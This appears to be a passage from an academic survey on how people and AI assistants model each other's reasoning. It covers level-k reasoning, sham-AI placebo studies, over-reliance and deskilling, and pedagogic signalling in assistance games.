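Each extra level multiplies the computation. If a party considers up to $M$ models of the other at every level, planning at level $\ell$ requires solving on the order of $M^\ell$ ordinary POMDPs. With four models at each level, that is 4 at level 1, 16 at level 2 and 1,024 at level 5. Four is also very few, since a person who assigns 20% probability to something and one who assigns 21% count as different models. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level, but this does not reduce the number of policies to choose among. *NestRL* avoids explicit nested beliefs by training policies one level at a time.

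### Level-k and cognitive hierarchies

Economists who study how people reason use simpler models, usually of a single decision. In a level-k model, a level-0 player ignores the others' reasoning and typically chooses at random. A level-k player chooses the best response to players at level $k-1$. The cognitive hierarchy of Camerer and colleagues differs in what a level-k player expects. She thinks the others are a mixture of all the lower levels, and she is right about the relative sizes of those groups. The share of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution,

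$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. They chose this form because each further step takes more working memory, so the ratio of level-k players to level-$(k-1)$ players should shrink as $k$ grows.

The standard test is the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks 33. In a level-k model, a level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and so picks 22. In a cognitive hierarchy with $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She therefore expects an average of 40 and picks 27.

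In an equilibrium, every player has correct beliefs about the others, but in both the level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models, every player above level 0 wrongly assumes that nobody else reasons as far as she does. A level-2 assistant that followed the level-k model would assume that the programmer is anticipating it, while one that followed the cognitive-hierarchy model would also allow for a programmer who pays it no attention.

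### How deep people reason

When groups play the beauty contest for the first time, the average is typically between 20 and 35. Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 sets of results from this game and its variants. The estimates of $\tau$ had a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1.3, but varied widely between groups.

| Group | People | Average number picked | Estimated steps ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|
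| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |

In 60 games of other kinds, the median estimate was 1.55. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) likewise reports that level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models often predict people's first responses better than equilibrium does.

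People can reason through more steps than these estimates suggest. A game theorist can work out that the equilibrium is 0 and still pick a higher number because she expects others to stop short of it. Depth also depends on whether the effort seems worthwhile. In one version of the game, Camerer and colleagues found that the estimate was at least twice as high when the prize was $4 per person rather than $1, though only 14 people played for the larger prize. In unpublished data on signalling games, where players must infer something about each other from a move, the estimate fell below one step. The researchers suggest that this inference uses up working memory. Working with an assistant is closer to a signalling game than to a beauty contest, since a person has to judge the assistant by what it does.

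Negotiators have repeated chances to reason about each other. In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) studied recursive theory of mind between negotiators who lack information about each other. Much of this research uses Coloured Trails, a board game in which players trade coloured chips to reach their goals. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the benefits of recursive theory of mind in this game drop off after three levels, both between software agents and when an agent negotiates with a person. At the third level, a negotiator considers that her partner is taking her reasoning about him into account.

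People reason at deeper levels when a task is less taxing. Van der Meulen and colleagues report levels of three or four in a numerical variant of rock-paper-scissors. In games with more complicated payoffs, people sometimes struggle with second-order reasoning, although step-by-step training helps. Negotiating with a capable software agent can also encourage people to use second-order theory of mind, as de Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge found in *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind* (2015). In simulations by de Weerd, agents without theory of mind had more trouble predicting others when more features of the environment changed over time, and agents with theory of mind scored higher.

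For most tasks, this evidence supports building assistants that reason to about level 2. Reasoning at deeper levels takes more computation and risks crediting the person with reasoning she hasn't done.

### A household assistant that tracks what she knows

*GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) bases a simulated household robot on the interactive POMDP. It cites the beauty-contest evidence for limiting the robot's depth and describes the design as two-level, counting levels 0 and 1. The robot has beliefs about where things are, where the person believes they are, and what she wants. It is a level-1 assistant because it does not estimate what she thinks of the robot.

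GOMA's task is to decide when to speak. For each fact $x$ that the robot knows, it compares what she would probably do next with what she would do if she also knew $x$:

$$\text{value of telling her } x = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^P_{+x} \,\|\, \pi^P\big) - C.$$

Here $\pi^P$ is her expected plan, $\pi^P_{+x}$ is her expected plan once she knows $x$, and $C$ is the penalty for interrupting her. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two plans differ. Suppose she needs plates, which are on the coffee table, and is deciding whether to look there or in the fridge. If telling her where they are would raise the chance that she goes to the table from 10% to 90%, the divergence is about 2.5 bits. Telling her where the lamp is would leave her plan unchanged, so its value would be $-C$. The robot sends the most valuable message, or stays silent if none has a positive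 value. It uses the same rule to decide when to ask her a question, with its own plan in place of hers.

A simulated person helped by GOMA finished household tasks in 20 steps on average, and took about 56% longer alone. Twelve real participants then each did one task alone and one with each of four assistants. They were fastest with GOMA and rated it highest.

Another assistant in the comparison mentioned the locations of objects at random. It did slightly better than a silent assistant when helping the simulated person, but no better with real participants, who stopped paying attention after too many irrelevant remarks. GOMA could not represent this reaction because it assumes that the person believes whatever it tells her. An assistant needs a model of her opinion of it to notice that she has stopped listening.

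Such a model can help an assistant work with real people. In the small word-guessing study by Çelikok and colleagues, the level-2 assistant, which expected people to steer it, was more successful than the level-1 assistant, which took their answers at face value.

### Language models and live users

Language models can answer questions about deeper nesting than any of these assistants uses. Nguyen surveys tests on GPT-4 and similar models in *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 performed about as well as adults on some standard tasks, such as stories about false beliefs, and some studies found that models did better than people on sixth-order questions. But simple changes to a test could make models fail, and most of the tests only asked models to answer questions.

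Taking part in a conversation is harder. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe tests in which models had to take the perspective of individual speakers in a dialogue. The models performed much worse on these tests and often included characters who were unaware of a fact when reasoning about it. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Still, Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, finds that most researchers who have studied the question remain sceptical about theory of mind in language models.

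A perfect score on story questions would not show how well a model tracks a live user. A story supplies the evidence and has a correct answer, but a programmer seldom states what she thinks her assistant knows, and her view can change with every reply. The assistant also has to use its estimate without being asked. Ying and colleagues' study included a language-model assistant that inferred the person's goal by the same method as GOMA. In the simulations, it reported only on the objects it was looking for itself and never mentioned things the person needed. Participants thought that GOMA understood their goal and that the language-model assistant did not, because they judged what each assistant knew about them from what it told them.

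### The objection from habit

People may adapt to assistants without any nested reasoning. Van der Meulen and colleagues argue that people mostly rely on scripts and shortcuts, and reason explicitly about other minds only when something unexpected happens. For example, someone whose colleague asks them to open a window may get up at once, and wonder about the request only after noticing that the colleague is sitting closer to the window. Learning can also look like deep reasoning. When the same group plays the beauty contest repeatedly, the average guess moves close to 0, but players could get there just by noticing that lower numbers keep winning.

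Software can also predict people without representing their beliefs. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite a statistical model trained on human play that did about as well at Coloured Trails as a model with explicit theory of mind. Another program, Maia, predicts a chess player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options.

The usual reply is that the assistant only has to predict how the person will respond, however she arrives at the response. Interactive POMDPs allow for this because Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi include "subintentional" models, which map a person's observations directly to her actions, alongside models with beliefs and goals. Calculating goal-attainment power also requires predicting only her actions, since her beliefs affect it only through what she does.

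This reply is weak because a model fitted to past behaviour may fail when the assistant itself changes. If the programmer reasons about the assistant, she would lengthen the function's name as soon as she read the note in her editor, but if she adapts by trial and error, she would carry on as before until a longer name happened to work. Records from before the note existed would not show which she does.

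Van der Meulen and colleagues describe cooperative counting tasks in which partners had to think about each other to settle on a strategy, but could then stop as long as the rules and the partner stayed the same. They recommend that AI systems likewise rely on scripts by default and reason explicitly about the person only when they need to. An assistant would need to do so again after each update that changes how it behaves.

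## What people do differently when they know a helper is present

A person may start working differently as soon as she hears that she has an assistant, before it has done anything for her. A simple comparison of people with and without an assistant mixes this reaction with the effect of the help. In the notation of the assistance game, the difference in expected reward splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi^P_1, \pi^A) - J(\pi^P_0, \varnothing) = \underbrace{J(\pi^P_1, \varnothing) - J(\pi^P_0, \varnothing)}_{\text{effect of the belief}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^P_1, \pi^A) - J(\pi^P_1, \varnothing)}_{\text{effect of the help}}.$$

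Here $\pi^P_1$ is how she acts when she thinks she has an assistant, $\pi^P_0$ is how she acts when she thinks she is alone, and $\varnothing$ is an assistant that does nothing. The two parts can have opposite signs. Someone who stops checking her work because she expects the assistant to catch her mistakes will make more of them, and the help may or may not make up for the extra mistakes.

### Sham assistants

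Researchers measure the effect of the belief alone by telling people that an AI is helping them when none is, like a placebo in a medical trial. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people scrambled words to solve. In one experiment, each person did 40 puzzles without an AI and 40 with one that supposedly read their stress from a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. In an earlier experiment, with 255 people in the analysis, the researchers described three set-ups to everyone, including one with no adjustment, and then told each person which one they would get.

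In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked people which of two letters it was. Electrodes on the participants' fingers supposedly let an AI adapt the pace to their stress. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In some rounds, the researchers described the mouse as enhanced by AI.

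| Task | People analysed | Own estimate, with and without the sham AI | Result, with and without the sham AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles (Kosch and colleagues) | 75 | 24.4 and 21.1 solved out of 40 | 61.2% and 60.8% solved |
| Letters (Kloft and colleagues) | 64 (58 for results) | 142 and 130 correct out of 200 | 90.1% and 89.4% correct |
| Mouse (von Felten and colleagues) | 28 | 5.6 and 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 5.6 and 5.5 bits per second |

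The last result combines speed and accuracy into the rate at which a person's clicks pick out targets.

Only the letter task showed an effect on performance. People were slightly more accurate with the sham AI and faster, at 604 milliseconds against 611. The effect size for speed (the difference divided by a standard deviation) was 0.12, where researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Practice between the first and second halves of the session had an effect of 0.39. In the word puzzles the effect size was 0.02, and the earlier experiment found no significant difference either. Von Felten and colleagues chose their sample to detect medium effects, so they could have missed an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues found.

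Warning people about an AI did not easily lower their expectations of it. Kloft and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI had reduced earlier users' performance and increased their stress, but these people, like the others, expected to do better with it. In a follow-up survey of 90 people, those who had to answer questions about the warning correctly before continuing no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster.

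Believing that a helper was present therefore changed what people thought they could do much more than what they did. However, these tasks gave them little chance to change strategy, because they couldn't share a mouse click with an assistant and had nothing to check. The belief can affect behavior more when people decide how hard to try or what to attempt.

### Less effort and less checking

In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 people a programming tutorial with feedback from a language model. They told some participants, truthfully, that the feedback came from an AI, and told others that it came from a human teaching assistant. Both groups waited a minute for it, while a third group got AI feedback almost at once.

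People who believed their assistant was human worked longer than those who waited equally long for feedback from an AI, with an effect size of 0.61. The p-value was 0.013, above the 0.01 threshold Morris and Maes had set because they were testing five measures. The comparison also leaves out the 23 of 50 people in the human-assistant group who did not believe their assistant was human. These doubters worked less time and wrote simpler code than people who knew their feedback came from an AI. Leaving them out weakens the random assignment, although doubters and believers were similar beforehand. The result is suggestive evidence that people put in less effort for a helper they know is a machine.

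A real assistant also lets people skip the work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. People with the assistant had solved more problems and skipped fewer than those without it, but after losing it they solved fewer and skipped more.

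In the first experiment, with 307 people in the analysis, those who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who never had it solved 73% and skipped 11%. Part of this gap may have arisen because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the early problems. This removed weak participants from the unassisted group but kept weak participants who had copied answers from the AI. A second experiment, with 585 people, used a test taken beforehand to select participants instead. The gap in problems solved narrowed, with 71% for the assisted group and 77% for the unassisted group, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

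The kind of help people asked for seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they mainly used it to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. The three kinds of user did about equally well on the first test, but they chose how to use the AI, so something else about them could explain the difference.

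Taking the answers was reasonable in one sense, because participants earned the same however many problems they solved and the instructions encouraged them to use the assistant as they liked. They could do more while the assistant was available, but less afterward than if they had never had it. Some of that loss came from missed practice, since the unassisted group had worked through every problem. Missed practice is a weaker explanation for the extra skipping in the first experiment, because wrong guesses weren't penalized.

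Checking the assistant's work is a separate decision. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always catches a mistake, and an uncaught mistake wastes 20 minutes. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of one minute, so it isn't worth doing, but at 20% it prevents an average loss of four minutes and is worthwhile. A person is delegating sensibly if she skips the check because she correctly believes the error rate is 5%. If the true rate is 20%, her power is lower than she thinks, and she may not find out without checking.

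In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) review evidence that fits this calculation. Explanations of an AI's output reduced over-reliance on it only when they made checking the output easy compared with doing the task. The review also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with losses mostly in decision-making tasks. The habit of not checking does no direct harm once the assistant is gone, but it leaves the person with less practice at spotting mistakes.

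### Bolder choices

People who think they have help may take more risks. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) tested this with a card game. Participants turned over cards to win points, but a losing card cost them points and ended the round. They saw the cards face up for a second before the cards were shuffled too fast to follow. They wore an electrode cap that supposedly played an inaudible sound to sharpen their thinking, and they played with the sound "on" and "off".

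The 27 people in the analysis expected to score 480 points with the sound and 347 without it. Overall, they did not clearly turn over more cards when they thought it was on. Those who expected to gain more from it took more risks, but the effect was small (0.15). Villa and colleagues measured these expectations rather than assigning them at random, so people who expected a large gain may have differed in other ways.

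Boldness can be the right response to help. Suppose a cautious method works 80% of the time, and a bold one works 95% of the time with an assistant to catch mistakes but only 50% without. If $q$ is the probability she gives to the assistant's working, she should be bold when

$$0.95q + 0.5(1-q) > 0.8,$$

which means when $q$ is above two-thirds. With a working assistant, her chance of reaching the goal rises from 80% to 95%. If the assistant has silently failed and she is still confident in it, her chance falls to 50%. If she knows it has gone, she can return to the cautious method and lose nothing. The danger comes from the time between the assistant's failure and her noticing it.

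### Probing what the assistant can do

People can reduce that danger by testing the assistant, but a casual test may mislead them. In the earlier word-puzzle experiment, Kosch and colleagues told one group that puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. The puzzles actually came in random order, and people in this group could have checked the description against the puzzles they got. Yet they later rated the puzzles as much more responsive to their performance than did people who had been told there was no adjustment (effect size 0.90).

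Random order resembles the system that Kosch and colleagues described. The words had three to eight letters, and people are more likely to fail on a long word. The next word is then likely to be shorter, simply because most words are. Likewise, people are more likely to solve a short word, and the next one is then likely to be longer. Someone who watched for easier puzzles after her mistakes would have seen many. She could have tested the pattern better by deliberately failing several short words to see whether long ones still appeared, but she would have lost points.

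A good probe therefore lowers a person's power briefly and can raise it for as long as she keeps using the assistant. The programmer who typed a longer function name to get Horner's method spent a few seconds and learned something she could use in every later file. This knowledge is of little use once the assistant is gone, unless its replacement works the same way. If the probe shows that the assistant does nothing, she benefits because she can stop relying on it right away.

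### Rewording and withholding information

Some programmers take comments they would otherwise have written for people and reword them as requests to a code assistant. This helps them get more of what they want while the assistant is there. The comments can cause problems later if they stay in the program, because they instruct a tool and explain nothing to a reader, which is one reason to delete them. Some people go further and reword things to teach the assistant what they want.

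People may also stop telling an assistant things. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) gives an invented example. Alice, who leads a software team, uses an assistant to allocate work. Her colleagues tell it about their personal constraints, but it keeps assigning tasks unfairly, so they stop mentioning those constraints. The assistant does not ask, and eventually Alice abandons it. The paper gives no data on how often this happens. It argues that an assistant trained on conversations between people may have had no examples of this response, and so may not have learned to ask follow-up questions.

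Some invented numbers show how the assistant goes wrong. Suppose 20% of the team have a constraint in a given week, and the assistant assumes that people with a constraint mention it 90% of the time. When someone says nothing, it calculates

$$P(\text{constraint} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2\%.$$

If people have given up and mention their constraints only 10% of the time, the true figure is about 18%. As users conclude that telling the assistant about a problem is pointless, the assistant becomes more confident that nobody has one.

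Withholding information from the assistant usually lowers a person's power while the assistant is present, because it has less information to help her with. Withholding can raise her power if the assistant would have used the information badly, for example by giving the worst tasks to whoever admitted to being busy. Once the assistant is gone, she has lost nothing by keeping quiet, unless her colleagues also relied on the assistant to pass the information on.

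### Tuning out redundant advice

Drivers who hear a collision warning every time they park in their own garage may stop listening to warnings. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) modeled this problem and used the model to plan when an assistant should stay silent. Their results come from a simulation with no human participants.

The simulated person makes a series of decisions, some in familiar situations and some in unfamiliar ones. Alone, she is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, but she follows it only with probability $\theta$, which Steyvers and Mayer call her engagement. It starts at 1 and changes after each decision:

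| What happened | New engagement |
|---|---|
| Advice, and she would have been right without it | $0.7\,\theta$ |
| Advice, and she would have been wrong without it | $\theta + 0.3(1-\theta)$ |
| No advice, and she was right | $\theta$ |
| No advice, and she was wrong | $\theta + 0.3(1-\theta)$ |

Redundant advice quickly lowers her engagement, $\theta$. After five pieces of it in familiar situations, $\theta$ has fallen from 1 to 0.17, and after ten to 0.03. If she meets an unfamiliar situation at that point, her chance of being right with advice is $0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.3$, or about 32%, which is hardly better than having no assistant. Her engagement recovers as she sees that the advice would have helped, but she makes mistakes in the meantime. Even in a long run of unfamiliar situations, constant advice keeps her engagement at only about 70% on average, because 30% of the time she would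 have been right anyway.

The planned policy cannot observe the person's engagement, so it estimates it from the situations she has faced and whether her decisions were correct. It mostly withholds advice when the situation is familiar. In one illustrative run of 100 decisions, the person was right 91% of the time with this policy, 85% when the assistant always advised and 77% when it never did. When Steyvers and Mayer let the situation change at random, with the other settings the same, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%. The gain from planning disappeared when she was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, because the best policy was then to advise every time.

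The result depends on rules for how a person engages with advice, which Steyvers and Mayer have not tested on people. The person has to know what she would have done without the advice, which is often hard to judge. The model also counts only correct decisions, so ignoring advice that is never wrong can only hurt her. In practice, ignoring messages can be sensible because reading them takes time. People do seem to react in roughly this way. Participants in Ying and colleagues' household study stopped paying attention to an assistant that made too many irrelevant remarks.

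In the simulation, ignoring the assistant lowers the person's power only while the assistant is there. Her unaided accuracy is fixed, so once the assistant is gone, she does equally well whichever policy it used. A real person might keep more of her own skill by ignoring the assistant.

### After months with a helper

The split between belief and help at the start of this section treats $\pi^P_0$, how a person acts when she thinks she is alone, as fixed. Long use of an assistant could change that too. The best-known field evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of doctors who use software to look for growths during a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors who use AI become worse at working without it.

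Budzyń and colleagues used colonoscopy records from four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They looked only at procedures done without the software, by 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjustment for other factors.

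The study shows that experienced doctors found fewer adenomas in real patients after the software was introduced. It cannot show that the software caused the decline, because neither doctors nor patients were randomly assigned. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that detection may have varied with the season or already been falling. The study also cannot separate lost skill from lower effort. A doctor who has come to rely on the software's highlights might still be able to find adenomas without them but search less carefully, and three months of records do not show whether her performance would recover.

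Trainees may respond differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with such software got better results in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so the difference could easily reflect who they were. Still, beginners could plausibly learn what to look for from the software's highlights, while experts may look less because of them. Few studies follow people long enough to tell. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only 11 observed people for more than one episode.

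Even if the software did cause the drop, relying on it could still be sensible. Suppose it raised detection by 10 percentage points when it was on and lowered it by 6 when it was off. Patients overall would benefit if doctors used it in more than 38% of procedures. A hospital that knew both figures could decide to use it every time and keep some unaided practice for days when it fails.

That choice would be delegation, because the hospital knows what it is giving up and can take the task back. The hospital loses control when its doctors do not realise that they have become worse at detecting adenomas unaided, or can no longer reverse the decline. A doctor is unlikely to notice the decline by herself, since she does not see the adenomas she misses.

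## Teaching an assistant through one's own actions

In an assistance game, a person has a reason to teach the assistant her goal through her actions, because an assistant that understands the goal can help her more. These can be actions that also advance the task, such as laying a block or chopping a tomato. A literal person chooses such actions only to advance the task, while a pedagogic person also considers what the assistant will learn from them.

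### Doing a task and showing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) tested whether people act differently when somebody is learning from them. Participants moved across a small grid to one of three goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group earned a bonus based on how well a partner who did not know the right goal performed after seeing their moves.

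Some routes to two of the goals also led partway towards another goal. People who were showing the goal took a more informative route in 61% of trials, compared with 35% for people who were just doing the task. The people showing the goal did this even though reaching it would have revealed it anyway.

A second experiment gave people more to teach, using a grid of orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points when stepped on, so there were $2^3 = 8$ possible reward functions, or rules for what each tile is worth. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those just doing the task walked efficiently to the finish, while those showing which colours were safe wandered over several safe colours and sometimes stepped back and forth between them. The second group revisited tiles 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times for the first. Both groups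 won about the same number of points.

Ho and colleagues model the person who is showing as someone who favours paths that would convince an observer:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\text{path} \mid \text{goal}) \propto P_{\text{observer}}(\text{goal} \mid \text{path})^{\alpha}.$$

The observer in this formula assumes that the person is just doing the task, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly she prefers the most convincing path. When people were showing the task, this model fitted their behavior better than a model of efficient planning did. A standard learning algorithm, which treats every path as an attempt to do the task, also learned the reward functions more accurately from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. An assistant that interprets actions this literally can therefore benefit from a person's teaching without modeling her as a teacher.

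*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot's scripted movements and gaze led people to change and exaggerate their demonstrations, even though the robot learned nothing.

### When each expects the other

An assistant can also consider that the person may be choosing her actions to be understood. She can then choose them expecting the assistant to consider this, which brings back the infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues ended the regress with an equilibrium in an assistance game.

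Let $Q(s, b, a^P, a^A; \theta)$ be the total reward that the two can expect if her goal is $\theta$, the assistant's belief about her goal is $b$, and they take actions $a^P$ and $a^A$. She tends to choose actions with a higher $Q$:

$$\pi^P(a^P \mid s, b, a^A; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^P, a^A; \theta)\big),$$

where $\beta$ again measures how reliably she picks the better action. The assistant uses this policy to update its belief by Bayes' rule:

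$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^P(a^P \mid s, b, a^A; \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

The two equations depend on each other. $Q$ includes the assistant's future help, which depends on its next belief $b'$, and $b'$ depends on her policy, which depends on $Q$. In a pedagogic–pragmatic equilibrium both equations hold at once, so the assistant interprets her actions correctly given how she chooses them, and she chooses sensibly given that interpretation. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can work out the assistant's current belief from its behaviour, and treat her mistakes in doing so as part of the noise that $\beta$ describes.

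One test of this idea used a simulated kitchen, where a person wants a particular meal but can't or won't say which. Soup and salad both need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, while soup needs the assistant to purée the tomatoes. In one example, the person wants soup, but the assistant initially thinks she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A pragmatic assistant concludes that she wants soup, because a pedagogic person who wanted salad would have added spinach. A literal assistant fails to work out the recipe after seeing her wait.

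Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal when there were four recipes and the assistant began with no idea which she wanted.

| How reliably she picks the better action | Literal person and literal assistant | Pedagogic person and pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Always | 71% | 100% |

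Both the person and the assistant are different in the right-hand column, so the table does not show how a pragmatic assistant would do with someone who was not trying to teach it. No real people took part.

As with function names and comments, more than one convention can be an equilibrium. If the person expects the assistant to fetch a red object when she presses a blue button, she should press blue when she wants red. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the convention that stands out, which here would be pressing the blue button to get a blue object.

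### Two shapes and one block each

Finding an equilibrium usually takes a great deal of computation, because the assistant has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of assistance games in which four levels of reasoning are enough:

- Level 0 is a literal person, who acts as if she were alone.
- Level 1 is a literal assistant, which assumes that she is at level 0.
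- Level 2 is a pedagogic person, who expects a literal assistant and considers how it will respond to each of her actions.
- Level 3 is a pragmatic assistant, which assumes that she is at level 2.

In their example, a person and an assistant build a shape from four blocks. The person lays the first block, which reveals nothing about the shape she wants, and the assistant puts a second on top of it. The person and then the assistant each add one more block, either at the side or on top. The low shape needs both of these blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong block loses one.

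Suppose she puts her block at the side. A literal person who wanted the low shape would always do this. A literal person who wanted the tall shape could start with either block, so she would do it half the time. If the literal assistant's belief in the low shape was $b$ beforehand, it is now

$$P(\text{low} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

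Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. Even if the assistant assumes she is perfectly rational, her move cannot make it any more confident, because someone who wanted the tall shape might have made the same move.

At $b = 0.2$ the ceiling is 0.33. The tall shape still looks twice as likely to the assistant, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her own block on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. She gets the tall shape whatever she does, and the same is true whenever $b$ is below one-third, because the ceiling is then below one-half.

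A pragmatic assistant expects someone who wants the tall shape to put her block on top, where the low shape has no block. It therefore treats a block at the side as evidence that she wants the low shape. The probability it assigns to the low shape approaches 1 as it assumes she is more rational, even if that probability started at 0.2 or lower. The assistant then completes the low shape.

A ceiling appears whenever every action that is best for one goal is also among the best for another. If the first goal has $k$ best actions and the other has $m$, the literal assistant's belief in the first goal after one such action cannot exceed

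$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}.$$

In the block example, $k$ is 1 and $m$ is 2. If the other goal had ten best actions, she would be less likely to pick by coincidence the one that also suited the first goal, and the ceiling at $b = 0.2$ would be 0.71. If exactly the same actions suited both goals, the assistant would learn nothing.

The ceiling applies to a single move. In a longer task with several independent choices of this kind, each side placement would double the odds on the low shape, so a literal assistant that started at a probability of 0.2 would reach 0.67 after three of them. The pragmatic assistant's advantage is largest when it must act on very little evidence.

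### What the signal depends on

The result holds only if the person loses nothing by signalling. Someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top, because the assistant can add the side block afterwards. If reaching the top took more effort, she might start at the side instead, and the pragmatic assistant would build the wrong shape.

Each goal must also have a different best signal. With two places to put a block, she can signal which of two shapes she wants. If she might want a third, at least two shapes would share a signal, and the assistant could not always tell from one move which she wanted.

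Outside this class of games, even finding a good pair of policies is hard. With ten goals and eight actions for each party, there are about 18 quadrillion possible pairs of simple policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives methods that let a person and an assistant, learning separately over many rounds, approach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, in which case randomised algorithms could quickly solve many problems that researchers believe are intractable.

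The person must also be close to perfectly rational, because her reason to signal can be very weak in the model. At $b = 0.2$, a literal assistant that always acted on its belief would build the tall shape after either placement, so a pedagogic person who expected such an assistant would gain nothing by choosing one placement over the other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore have her imagine a literal assistant that sometimes acts against its own belief, and does so more often when it is less sure.

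If the imagined assistant's own reliability is set to 1, it would make a mistake 34% of the time after a side placement and 12% after a top placement. If she wants the tall shape, starting on top is worth 1.76 points on average and starting at the side is worth 1.32. If she wants the low shape, starting at the side is worth 0.68 points and starting on top is worth −0.24. A perfectly rational person would therefore always give the right signal.

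A less reliable person would sometimes give the wrong signal, and a pragmatic assistant that allowed for this would learn less from her. After a side placement, it would assign the low shape a probability of 0.95 if her $\beta$ were 10, 0.71 if it were 5 and 0.31 if it were 1. The signal also weakens if she imagines a more reliable assistant. Raising the imagined assistant's reliability from 1 to 10 would cut the advantage of starting on top from 0.44 points to about 0.0025. She would then need a $\beta$ about 170 times as high to signal as consistently as before.

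Real people might reach the same convention more simply, by noticing that a block on top can only mean the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested no users, so it is unclear how many would. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, people trying to show their goal took the route that revealed it more clearly in well over half of trials, but far from all.

### Which wrong assumption costs more

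A designer often can't tell whether a person will be literal or pedagogic. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which wrong assumption does more harm. They proved that a pragmatic assistant with a literal person does no better than any of the other three pairings of person and assistant.

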